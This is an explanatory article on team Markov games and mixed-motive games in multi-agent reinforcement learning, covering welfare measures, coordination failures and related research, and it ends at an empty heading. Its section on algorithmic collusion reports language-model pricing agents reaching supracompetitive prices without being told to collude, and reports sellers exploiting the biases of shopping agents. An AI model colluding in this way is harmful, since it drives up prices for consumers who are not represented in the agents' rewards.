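# Team Markov games and mixed-motive games: maximising joint value and promoting social welfare in multi-agent learning

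## What are team Markov games and mixed-motive games?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent learning studies several agents in the same environment, for example robots that share a warehouse floor or players in a video game. Each agent's best action then depends on what the others do, and the others are usually learning too.

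*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides research on cooperation into two main lines with different goals. The first concerns team Markov games, in which all agents receive the same reward and the aim is to maximise its total. The second concerns mixed-motive games, in which each agent has its own reward and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The aim there is to find common ground among the agents and ways to raise the group's welfare. Both kinds of game are Markov games, and they differ only in their reward functions.

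### From one agent to several

The single-agent model, the Markov decision process, has five parts: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

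A policy π is a rule for acting: for each state it gives a probability for each action. The value of a policy from state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of a corridor with three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell earns 1 and ends the task, and γ is 0.9. From the middle cell, the value of walking right satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.976. From the left-hand cell, it is about 0.857. An agent that knows the optimal Q-function can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in each state, and it never has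 to randomise.

A Markov game (also called a "stochastic game" in game theory) changes two of the five parts. Each of n agents has its own action set, all agents act at once, and the next state depends on the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Each agent i also has its own reward function Rᵢ(s, a), and so its own value Vᵢ(s), which depends on every agent's policy. Because there are n values instead of one, "the best policy" no longer has an obvious meaning.

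In a team Markov game, all agents have the same reward function, R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ = R, so their n values become a single joint value. *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (Wang and Sandholm, 2002) requires only that the agents' expected rewards be equal, since noise may give two agents different rewards at a given moment. A central controller that chose the whole joint action would face an ordinary Markov decision process, and Garrido-Merchán shows that the optimal value of this process equals the best that any joint policy can reach. The process can be very large, since ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. The equivalence also assumes a central planner. Separate agents that each choose their own part of an optimal plan may choose parts of different plans.

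A general-sum Markov game is one whose reward functions are unconstrained. Team games and purely competitive games are special cases, and mixed-motive games fall between them.

### Schelling's scale

The idea of a scale with two extremes comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Game theorists of the 1950s divided games into zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and all the rest. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) objected that this division hides the opposite case, in which the players win or lose together.

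The outcomes of a two-player game can be plotted as points, with one player's payoff on each axis. The points all lie on a falling line in a game of pure conflict and on a rising line in a game of pure common interest. In a mixed-motive game, at least one pair of points is joined by a rising line and at least one pair by a falling line. The prisoner's dilemma is an example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Moving from (1, 1) to (3, 3) helps both players, while moving from (0, 5) to (5, 0) helps one at the other's expense.

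In Schelling's example, Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty ride separate trains, and each must choose a station to get off at without communicating. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they meet, the game is pure conflict. If both win whenever they meet, it is pure common interest. If both win by meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at another, their motives are mixed. In all three versions, the right choice depends on what each expects the other to expect. Schelling therefore rejected the habit of treating players with identical interests as a single person with a trivial problem.

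In a game of pure common interest, players must agree on more than the ranking of outcomes. Two players may both prefer A to B and B to C, yet disagree about whether to take B for certain or gamble on A and C at even odds. Schelling therefore required the points plotting one player's payoff against the other's to lie on a straight line. Identical reward functions meet this condition. Markov games need the stricter condition because transitions are random and every policy amounts to a gamble.

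Schelling used "mixed-motive" to describe the ambivalent relation between players who are neither partners nor opponents. He complained that there was no good word for such a player; Du and colleagues use "co-player". The 2005 economics Nobel committee stressed his observation that almost all decisions among several people mix common and conflicting interests. *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum for newcomers, gives the same reason for concentrating on mixed-motive games. It adds that commercial incentives are more likely to drive progress on fully cooperative games.

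### One football team, three sets of rewards

Du and colleagues explain the difference with a football team, with the opposing side treated as a fixed part of the environment. In the first version, every player cares only about winning, so they all have the same reward and are playing a team Markov game. The challenge is to find the best strategy and carry it out. If the players knew that strategy, each would be content with their part in it.

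In the second version, each player also earns a bonus for every goal they personally score, so a player may shoot when a pass would serve the team better. Suppose the player with the ball has a 30 per cent chance of scoring, and a teammate would have a 50 per cent chance after a pass. Let a goal be worth 1 to every member of the team and a further b to the scorer. Passing is then worth 0.5 to the player with the ball, and shooting is worth 0.3 × (1 + b). If b exceeds two-thirds, shooting is worth more to the player, although the team scores less often. With a smaller bonus, the players' rewards still differ, but passing remains the best choice.

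In the third version, the opposing team's manager offers a far larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal. The goal bonus was roughly aligned with winning the match, but this offer conflicts with it, so even players who knew the winning strategy would have reason to abandon it. Du and colleagues use this version to introduce social dilemmas, games in which temptation or fear leads each player to make choices that leave everyone worse off than if they had all cooperated.

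A large enough bonus for ordinary goals also produces a social dilemma, so the boundary between the second and third versions is less sharp than the example suggests. Suppose b is 1 and two teammates take turns in the position with the ball. Each collects an average of 0.75 per attack if both always pass, and 0.45 if both always shoot. Yet whoever has the ball collects 0.6 by shooting and only 0.5 by passing.

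### Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium when no agent can raise its own value by changing only its own policy. Formally, Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ, where π₋ᵢ* denotes the other agents' policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium.

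An outcome is Pareto optimal when no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because both players prefer (3, 3) to (1, 1). The other three outcomes are, including the two in which one player takes everything, so a Pareto optimal outcome can still be exploitative.

In a team game, all agents have the same value, so a joint policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest joint value. Every such policy is also a Nash equilibrium, because if one agent could gain by changing only its own policy, the joint value would rise above its maximum. But Garrido-Merchán proves that a Nash equilibrium of a team game can fall short of the optimum by any amount, which is why Wang and Sandholm's target is an *optimal* Nash equilibrium.

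Mixed-motive games have no joint value that all agents want to maximise. Fink and Takahashi showed in 1964 that every general-sum Markov game with discounting has an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. But a game may have several equilibria that favour different agents, and all of them may be poor for the group.

### Learning while others learn

The simplest way to train several agents is to give each one a single-agent algorithm. Such an agent is called an independent learner, and it treats its co-players as part of the environment. A common choice is Q-learning, in which the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) after each step part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

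This is sound as long as the co-players' policies stay fixed. Agent i then faces a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities and rewards are averages over the others' actions. When the others learn too, those averages change, and the convergence guarantee of Q-learning no longer applies. This problem is called non-stationarity.

The stag hunt shows how an agent's best action can depend on its partner's behaviour. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Each receives a reward of 4 if they hunt the stag together. Hunting a hare gives a reward of 3 whatever the partner does, and hunting the stag alone gives 1. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, the expected reward for hunting stag is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, which is higher than the reward for hunting hare when p exceeds two-thirds. An agent whose partner hunts stag 80 per cent of the time should therefore learn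 to hunt stag. If the partner's rate then drifts down to 50 per cent, the agent should switch to hare, even though the rules of the game have not changed.

Researchers who want high joint value see a non-stationary, or shifting, environment as a defect, and a common remedy in team games is to use information from all agents during training. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) instead call it "a feature, not a bug", because they wanted to observe what self-interested learners do to one another.

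### What the agents can see

So far every agent has seen the whole state. In a partially observable Markov game, agent i receives only an observation oᵢ and chooses its actions based on the history of its own observations and actions. A team Markov game with this kind of partial observability, where all agents share a reward, is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

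Restricting each agent to its own information can change which behaviour is best. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a victim is behind one of two doors with equal probability, and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. They score 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. A planner who saw both signals could expect a score of 6. If the rescuers score −20 for entering different doors, following their own signals gives an expected score of −0.4, so they do better to ignore the signals and always enter the same agreed door, which gives 0. If they score only −2 for entering different doors, following the signals gives 5.36. The penalty for failing to coordinate therefore determines whether the private information is worth using, even though the signals are equally accurate in both cases.

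Partial observability also creates a planning difficulty that a single agent does not face. A lone agent that cannot see the state can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and safely forget the rest of its history. With two agents, this summary is no longer enough, because each must predict the other, whose actions depend on observations that the first has never had. Ordinary Markov decision processes can be solved in polynomial time, but planning for a Dec-POMDP over a limited number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. Mixed-motive research mostly works with partial observability as well, though Du and colleagues note that authors sometimes leave it out of the terminology.

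### How the two lines formed

Lloyd Shapley analysed zero-sum Markov games in 1953, four years before the appearance of Markov decision processes, the single-agent model that textbooks present first. Michael Littman discovered this after he had brought Markov games into machine learning, and acknowledged it in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), he gave each agent its own reward function in the general definition but treated only two players with opposite interests, and conceded that this excludes cooperation.

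The test game was one-against-one football on a four-by-five grid. Policies from ordinary Q-learning won no games against challengers trained to beat them, since a defender can block any predictable attack. Littman's new algorithm, minimax-Q, can learn policies that randomise, and two of these won 35 and 37.5 per cent of their games against their own challengers.

In 1996 Craig Boutilier studied games in which all agents receive identical rewards, which he called multi-agent Markov decision processes. He proposed a convention in which the agents use a fixed order to choose among equally good joint actions. Wang and Sandholm wanted agents to coordinate without a convention imposed by a designer. Their 2002 algorithm, optimal adaptive learning, was the first to converge with probability 1 to an optimal Nash equilibrium in any team Markov game.

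Markov games proved harder to solve when agents had separate rewards. Hu (1998), in *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, extended Littman's framework from zero-sum to general-sum games with two players. Littman later called the general-sum case extremely subtle and doubted whether it has a meaningful solution. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues asked what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule, whereas most earlier researchers had asked what each agent should do. Their sequential social dilemmas are Markov games in which cooperation and defection are policies learned over many steps instead of single moves.

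### What each line assumes

Researchers studying the two kinds of game also adopted different working assumptions about who owns the agents and what the agents may share. In the table, only the difference in rewards follows from the definitions. The other entries describe common practice, and exceptions are easy to find. For example, Leibo and colleagues ran both agents in one simulation and could have pooled their data, but kept the learners independent as a modelling assumption.

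| | Team Markov game | Mixed-motive game |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rewards? | One designer writes one reward function for all agents. | Each agent has its own reward function, which may stand for a separate owner or interest. |
| Who controls the agents? | Usually one party, which can train them as a unit. | Often several parties. Each agent's learning serves its own reward. |
| What may training pool? | All agents' observations and actions, and the shared reward, if a simulator gives access to them. | Often nothing. Methods that do pool data need a separate value estimate for each agent's reward. |
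| What counts as a solution? | A joint policy with the highest joint value. | No single standard: an equilibrium, a Pareto-optimal outcome or high social welfare, depending on the study. |
| What does an agent know about its co-players? | They have the same reward. It may not know their policies or what they see. | Their rewards differ from its own and may be private, so it cannot count on them to act in its interest. |

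## What does each line of research try to maximise?

In every multi-agent learning experiment, the agents learn to increase their rewards, and the researcher scores how well the group has done. In a team Markov game, the reward and the score are the same number. For all the team-game methods that Du and colleagues reviewed, the reported result is the shared reward or the proportion of games won. In a mixed-motive game, each agent i maximises only its own value Vᵢ. The researcher must then combine the n values into one score using a social welfare function, W(V₁, …, Vₙ), which the agents need not have access to.

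Even in a team game, the agents' objective differs slightly from the researchers' measure, because agents usually maximise a discounted sum of rewards while researchers add up an episode's rewards without discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about a twentieth of its full value in the agents' objective.

### Why a team game needs no welfare function

In a team game, all n agents have the same value V. The sum of their values is nV, the average and minimum are both V, and the product is Vⁿ. Each of these rises with V (assuming V is positive, for the product), so they all rank the joint policies in the same order, as does any welfare function that rises when everyone gains. The Pareto optimal joint policies, which are those with the highest joint value, are therefore also the best by every such measure.

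The designer still has to make the difficult choices, but makes them earlier, when writing the reward function. If a shared reward gives warehouse robots 1 point per parcel and subtracts 50 per collision, the designer has already decided that avoiding one collision is worth 50 parcels.

Pareto optimality narrows the choice of outcome much less when agents have different rewards. Suppose two agents can reach rewards of either (10, 0) or (4, 4). Both outcomes are Pareto optimal, since moving from one to the other always hurts one of the agents. Ng points out in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that economists can analyse Pareto optimality without comparing one person's gains with another's, but that questions of distribution require such comparisons.

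### Measures of welfare

Three welfare functions are especially common:

- The utilitarian sum is V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ. Applied to the agents' rewards over an episode, it gives the collective return, which Du and colleagues found to be the one measure that mixed-motive researchers agree on.
- The egalitarian minimum is min(V₁, …, Vₙ), the value of the worst-off agent.
- The Nash product is V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ, for values that are not negative. It comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining.

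Researchers often add a measure of equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard statistic of income inequality. If Gᵢ is agent i's return, the total of its own rewards over an episode, then

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ Gᵢ).

The table compares the outcomes (4, 4) and (10, 0). Its last column shows what (4, 4) becomes when a change of units triples the second agent's rewards. The change does not affect (10, 0).

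| Measure | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (4, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| Egalitarian minimum | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Nash product | 0 | 16 | 48 |
| Equality | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

In the original units, (10, 0) has the higher sum, while (4, 4) has the higher minimum and the higher product. Equality (E) also favours (4, 4), but it is not a welfare function on its own, because (1, 1) would score just as well. If one agent takes everything, E is 1/n rather than 0, which is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.08 for twelve. Negative returns can push E outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, returns of 3 and −2 give −1.5.

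Sustainability measures when the rewards arrive:

S = E[ (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ ],

where the E outside the brackets stands for an expectation and tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i receives a positive reward. An agent that collects steadily through a 1,000-step episode has a tᵢ of about 500. If it grabs everything in the first 200 steps at a steady rate, tᵢ is about 100. The formula ignores quantity, so one apple at step 900 beats a steady harvest.

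Perolat, Beattie and colleagues introduced this measure in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) because they thought no single number could track a group with mixed incentives. In their experiment, independent learners collected apples that grew back faster when more apples remained nearby, and not at all once an area was bare. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. At the start of training, the agents moved at random and did well because apples stayed plentiful. From about episode 900, they harvested so quickly that the stock collapsed, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random.

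The collective return recovered from about episode 1,500 and eventually passed its early level because agents had learned to shoot each other. With fewer of them harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to regrow. The collective return alone would make the group's problem look solved, but Perolat and colleagues also tracked "peace", the average number of agents not in time-out, which fell steadily while collective return and sustainability rose. Inequality also increased on maps where agents could keep others out of part of the orchard.

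### Comparing rewards between agents

The last column of the table shows a problem with maximising the sum. Tripling all of one agent's rewards gives that agent no reason to behave differently, because the same policy still has the highest expected return. But tripling them changes which outcome has the higher sum, which is now 16 for (4, 12) and 10 for (10, 0). The Nash product of every outcome triples, so their order stays the same.

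The minimum gives the same answer as before in this example, but only by coincidence. For instance, (3, 3) has a higher minimum than (6, 2), but tripling the second agent's rewards turns them into (3, 9) and (6, 6), and (6, 6) then has the higher minimum.

Moving an agent's zero point can change which outcome has the higher product. If the second agent receives 5 extra points in both of the original outcomes, they become (10, 5) and (4, 9), with products of 50 and 36. The first outcome now has the higher product. It still has the higher sum, because the extra points raise both totals equally. A researcher who uses the sum must therefore decide how large each agent's unit is, while one who uses the product must decide where each agent's zero lies. Bargaining theorists usually set zero at what the agent would get without an agreement.

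Watching the agents can't reveal the right unit, because they behave the same way whichever unit is used. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. One response is to rescale each agent's rewards to run from 0 at its worst outcome to 1 at its best. In the example, this turns (10, 0) and (4, 4) into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have equal sums. It also makes the ranking depend on which outcomes are included. Ng defends comparisons between people and, following the economist Francis Edgeworth, uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as the unit. There is no obvious equivalent for a program whose designer chose its rewards. If the rewards stand for profits, money gives a common unit, although the same amount may matter more to one owner than to another.

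### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that anyone who accepts a few plausible conditions must judge social outcomes by a sum of utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out his aggregation theorem as a result about lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. It has three conditions:

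1. The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for the group, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. This means that some number for each outcome exists such that the better lottery always has the higher expected number.
2. Each individual's ranking of lotteries, in terms of what is better for that individual, obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for every individual, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better overall.

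The third condition implies that the overall utility of a lottery depends only on the individuals' utilities, so it can be written as F(u₁, …, uₙ). If a coin toss decides between two outcomes, each individual's utility for the toss is the average of their utilities for the two outcomes, and by the first condition the overall utility is an average too. F must therefore give the same result whether the averaging is done before or after applying it, and the same holds for any odds. Only a linear function has this property, so F is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The third condition makes all the weights positive.

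The minimum causes a problem whether it is taken before or after averaging. Suppose the agents can have either a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) or a certain (4, 4). Each agent expects 5 from the coin toss, so both prefer it. If a researcher computes the minimum in each episode and then averages, the coin toss scores 0 and the certain outcome scores 4, contrary to both agents' preferences. Averaging first gives scores of 5 and 4, which match their preferences, but breaks the first condition because the coin toss scores 5 although each of its possible results scores 0. The Nash product has the same problem. Experimenters face this choice whenever they average over episodes, and the order can change their results.

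Some critics would give up the first condition. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that when two people have equal claims to an indivisible good, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than handing it to one of them. A weighted sum with equal weights gives 10 in both cases.

The most discussed objection to Harsanyi's theorem concerns what its utilities measure. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that the theorem was first hailed as pathbreaking, until Amartya Sen argued that it had little relevance to social ethics. Harsanyi's utilities are numbers that represent how an individual ranks gambles. Sen and John Weymark replied that a person's well-being might be, for example, the square root of that number. Well-being would then rank all certain outcomes in the same order as utility, but adding it up would give different totals. Harsanyi would have shown that overall good is a sum of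 utilities, without showing that it is a sum of well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection".

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that, before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one particular numerical scale among the many that give the same order. If so, Harsanyi had no definite quantity to confuse with his utilities, and his proposal was a reasonable way to make a vague idea exact. But she accepts the separate criticism that the theorem leaves the weights open. Each individual's utilities come from that individual's own ranking, so different individuals' utilities have no common unit, and weights that are equal in one set of units are unequal in another.

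This second criticism matters more for learning agents. They maximise expected return by design, so the second condition holds if their rewards represent what is good for them. A researcher who accepts the other two conditions then has a reason to use a sum, but the theorem does not determine whether the second agent in the table should count once or three times.

### Agents with different rewards and one goal

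Some models lie between the two lines of research. In the one proposed by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, each agent has its own reward function and sees only its own rewards, but every agent aims at the average over the whole group. They had in mind systems such as sensor networks and traffic control, where a central controller may be too expensive or may not exist. The agents maximise

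J = lim (1/T) Σₜ E[ (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ,ₜ ] as T goes to infinity,

where rᵢ,ₜ is agent i's reward at step t. There are two averages here, one over agents and one over time. *Finite-Sample Analysis For Decentralized Batch Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Networked Agents* (2018) uses a discounted version. If all the reward functions are identical, the average is simply the shared reward, so the model includes team Markov games as a special case.

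In an ordinary team game, each agent can estimate the joint value from the rewards it receives. Here an agent's own rewards tell it about only one part of the objective. Zhang and colleagues therefore let neighbours in a communication network exchange value estimates. Each agent has a critic, which estimates the value of joint actions, and an actor, which chooses the agent's own actions. At each step, the agent

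1. updates its critic using its own reward,
2. mixes the critic's parameters with those of its neighbours, and
3. adjusts its actor in the direction that the critic recommends.

The first operation moves the critics apart, each towards its own agent's reward, and the second brings them back together. This spreads information about everyone's rewards through the network while keeping the rewards themselves private. Zhang and colleagues proved that their algorithms converge when the critics are linear functions, assuming that every agent can see the full state and everyone's actions.

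The model is mathematically a team game and assumes away the conflict of a mixed-motive game. Given a choice between rewards of (10, 0) and (4, 4), both agents pursue the first because its average is 5 rather than 4, even though the second agent gets nothing. If the second agent cared only about its own reward, it would do better to exaggerate. By reporting three times its true rewards, it would make the averages appear to be 5 and 8, and the group would switch to (4, 4). The model therefore suits agents with a single owner, or with owners who have already agreed on both the goal and the units. Some researchers also train ordinary mixed-motive agents on the sum of their rewards, which imposes this goal from outside.

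### More cooperation, less welfare

Mixed-motive studies often report how much agents cooperate as well as what they earn. Du and colleagues found little agreement on how to measure cooperation. Some studies count the waste agents clear from a river, while others count how often agents give each other gifts. These counts leave out the resources used to get agents to cooperate. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) showed that rewards and punishments, whether from peers or an institution, can produce high cooperation but lower welfare.

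That work belongs to evolutionary game theory, where members of a population copy strategies that pay better. The same is true of Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*. One of their models uses the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b, and a defector gives nothing. An institution spends θ on each cooperator, who receives aθ. If a is less than 1, some of the money disappears on the way. Welfare is the total payoff of the population minus the institution's spending, and with i cooperators it comes to

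i × (b − c − (1 − a)θ).

Let b be 2, c be 1 and a be 0.8. Each cooperator then adds 1 − 0.2θ to welfare, which is 0.6 for a reward of 2 and 0.2 for a reward of 4. With a reward above 5, a population of cooperators has lower welfare than a population of defectors on whom the institution spends nothing. Yet the long-run frequency of cooperation keeps rising as θ increases. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the reward that maximises welfare is either zero or close to the amount that just cancels the disadvantage of cooperating, and that it gets closer to that amount the more strongly players favour strategies with higher payoffs. With these numbers and 100 players, that amount is about 1.28.

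This result comes partly from how the model adds up welfare. It counts welfare only while cooperators and defectors coexist, so a reward that keeps the population mixed for longer scores higher. This is why a finite reward is best even when a is exactly 1, although the transfer then wastes nothing and more cooperation can only help in any given round. When a is below 1, larger rewards waste more money and cooperation cannot rise above 100 per cent, so the conflict does not depend on this way of counting. When a is above 1, large rewards increase both cooperation and welfare, but they conflict with the institution's budget.

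Punishment is harder to justify by this measure, because the institution's spending and the defector's loss both reduce welfare. Nguyen and colleagues found that the best level of punishment was often zero. They chose a benefit 25 times the cost to show a case where the best level was above zero.

In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 agents on a grid. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and copied the most successful one, and an institution rewarded cooperators that had fewer than three cooperating neighbours. Among the rewards that brought cooperation above 90 per cent, the cheapest was about 2.6 per cooperator, but welfare was highest at about 3.0. In their calculations for populations without a grid, the best reward for welfare was sometimes also the best for cooperation,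 for instance when a was 1 and selection was strong. The gap between the two rewards therefore depends on the setting, but a high rate of cooperation is not enough to show that welfare is high.

### Whose rewards count?

A sum over all agents leaves out anyone who is not an agent in the model. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them 2 per unit, to ten customers who value it at 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. If competition drives the price down to 2, nine customers buy. The sellers make no profit, and the customers gain 36 in total, where each buyer's gain is the product's value to them minus the price. If both sellers charge 6, only five customers buy. The sellers make a total profit of 20, and the customers gain 10.

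The sellers face a social dilemma because either could take the whole market by charging slightly less than 6. If they learn not to undercut each other, their collective return rises from 0 to 20, and a researcher who measures only that return would report a success. But the total including customers falls from 36 to 30. The shared reward in a team game may also exclude everything that happens outside the team.

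Algorithmic collusion is the usual term for independent pricing algorithms learning to keep prices supracompetitive, meaning above the competitive level. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea to around 2015, but experiments with learning sellers are older. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak simulated firms that used Q-learning to decide how much to produce, and the firms generally learned to collude, though seldom fully. Algorithmic collusion became widely discussed after Emilio Calvano and colleagues published experiments in 2020 with Q-learners that set prices repeatedly. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that independent Q-learners can reach supracompetitive prices without communicating, although the stability of those prices depends on the timing of moves and on what the sellers can observe.

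Q-learners that set prices often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), this led Sara Fish and colleagues to ask whether large language models, programs trained to produce text, would collude without these limitations. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), they found that pricing agents built on such models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went.

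More recent experiments suggest that this cooperation depends on the sellers being alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical language models colluded readily, but a language model paired with a Q-learner did not. The language model tried to signal its willingness to cooperate through its prices, but the Q-learner, which adjusted by trial and error, could not interpret the signals. The language model then turned to defensive pricing. Prices had not settled after 1,000 periods, and repeated cuts pushed them towards the competitive level. The paper proposes that regulators encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithm in order to lower the sellers' collective return.

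Customers may not escape the problem by using their own agents. *Institutional AI* describes a 2026 study in which online platforms and sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of shopping agents built on language models. Consumers lost out, although the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

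## Why can agents that share one reward still fail?

Agents that share a reward have no conflict of interest, but they can still settle on a poor joint policy because each agent controls only its own part of the policy and judges that part by what its teammates are currently doing.

### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) uses a game with one state and two agents to show that agents that share one reward can still fail. One agent chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and both receive the number in the cell where the two meet.

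| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents do not know the table and learn by playing repeatedly. They use Q-learning and choose each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T). The temperature T starts high, which makes the choices almost random, and falls over time until the agents nearly always take the action with the highest Q-value.

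Early on, each agent therefore faces a partner that picks at random. The row agent's actions are then worth, on average,

- a: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 ≈ −6.33
- b: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 ≈ −5.67
- c: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 ≈ 1.67

For the column agent the averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents come to prefer c, and they receive 5. Once the column agent mostly plays c, the row agent can raise the reward to 6 by switching to b. The column agent can then raise it to 7 by also switching to b. The simulated agents followed this path from 5 to 6 to 7 and stopped there. With both playing b, if either agent alone tries a, both receive −30.

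Both agents have to switch to a at about the same time to get the reward of 11. If the column agent divides its play between a and b, a is the row agent's best choice only when the column agent plays a more than 73 per cent of the time. Garrido-Merchán calls this failure "relative overgeneralisation". Averaging over everything a partner might do penalises an action that is excellent with some of the partner's choices but disastrous with others.

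Observing the partner's actions helps little. Claus and Boutilier also tested "joint-action learners", which observe both actions and keep a separate estimate for every cell of the table. Such an agent can estimate correctly that one cell gives a reward of 11. But when it chooses an action, it weights the cells by how often its partner has played each action so far, so it compares nearly the same averages as a learner that doesn't observe its partner. Claus and Boutilier showed that both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium if they keep trying every action while exploring less and less, but the result doesn't guarantee that it will be the best one.

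### Penalties and the speed of settling down

Their penalty game adds the problem of choosing between two equally good outcomes. The number k is zero or negative.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | k |
| b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| c | k | 0 | 10 |

Both agents receive 10 if they both choose a or both choose c, but they receive the penalty k if one chooses a and the other chooses c. Against a partner who chooses at random, a and c each have an expected reward of (10 + k)/3 and b has 2/3, so b has the highest expected reward when k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier varied k from 0 to −100, with 100 trials per setting, and the chance of reaching either of the best equilibria fell as the penalty grew. At k = −100, they considered it virtually certain that the agents would settle on b, with a reward of 2.

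That certainty depends on how fast the agents stop exploring. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, ran independent Q-learners on the same game with k = −100. The agents started each 3,000-round trial at a temperature of 5,000 and multiplied it by a fixed factor after every round.

| Factor per round | Trials that reached a best equilibrium |
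|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 62% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 97% |
| 0.998 | 73% |

If the temperature falls quickly, the agents commit to actions while their estimates still reflect a random partner. The slowest schedule leaves the temperature at about 12 after 3,000 rounds, so those agents had probably not yet settled. Agents can therefore coordinate despite a penalty of −100, but only with a schedule that Matignon and colleagues had to find by trial and error. In the climbing game, even with their best schedule, independent Q-learners reached the payoff of 11 in only 16 per cent of trials.

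An obvious remedy is optimism, where an agent values each action by the best result it could bring. Claus and Boutilier tried this in the penalty game with k at −10, and the agents did poorly because a and c both look worth 10, which leaves them no way to agree on one. When the agents also considered how likely the partner was to make the matching choice, they reached 10 every time. These experiments were preliminary, and the method requires agents that can see each other's actions. The climbing game remains a standard test, and *QSIM* (2026) notes that many algorithms still get stuck at its safer outcomes.

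### An algorithm that does reach the optimum

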